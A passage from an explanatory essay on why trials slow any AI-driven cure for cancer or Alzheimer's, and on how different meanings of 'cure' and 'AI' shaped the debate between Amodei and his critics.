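COVID-19 vaccines moved much faster, but infections during a pandemic occur within weeks, so researchers soon knew who had been protected. Cancers take longer to return. In the melanoma vaccine trial, the two groups did not begin to differ until after the first six months. Alzheimer's disease is harder still because the essay's goal is prevention, and researchers may have to observe healthy people for years to learn whether a treatment has kept them well. Regulators could accept an earlier sign, such as a change in the brain, in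 place of the disease itself, but they would then be relying on that sign to predict the benefit to patients.

### Biology and terminology

Little of this disagreement comes from confusing chatbots with other kinds of AI. Ricks and Topol object that too much of biology is unmeasured and that trials take years, and these objections would apply equally to AlphaFold, a language model or a superhuman scientist. Amodei's best answer, that very effective drugs need shorter trials, is also a claim about biology and medicine, and it is not yet settled.

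Two other words did cause confusion, and one was "cure". The essay describes a world without most cancers, the video describes one where cancer is a relic, and Kirchuk proposed one where patients live with it for decades. These are very different outcomes, so people who appeared to disagree about when a cure would arrive may have been partly disagreeing about what counts as one.

People also meant different things by "AI", and the important distinction was between present and future systems. Amodei's essay assumes a powerful AI that would do the work of many excellent scientists, while several critics were judging what today's tools can do for drug companies. *AI vs Cancer*, a March 2026 essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky, is hopeful about existing AI but sceptical that superintelligence would cure the disease. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) summarizes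 her argument as being that intelligence is often not what is missing. No system can analyse patient data that nobody collected, and a treatment is of limited use to people it would bankrupt. Javorsky also lost a father to cancer, as she told the Center for Humane Technology, but she reached a different conclusion from Amodei about where to put the effort.

The video's audience may have been more confused than the experts. Some investors probably assume that a company with a very good chatbot is close to curing diseases, but no one has published a survey of them. Amodei, who made the boldest forecast in the dispute, cannot have made that mistake. He has a doctorate in biophysics and knows exactly how a language model differs from a structure predictor. He told an interviewer in February 2026 that he had gone into biophysics to cure disease, according to The Singju Post (2026).
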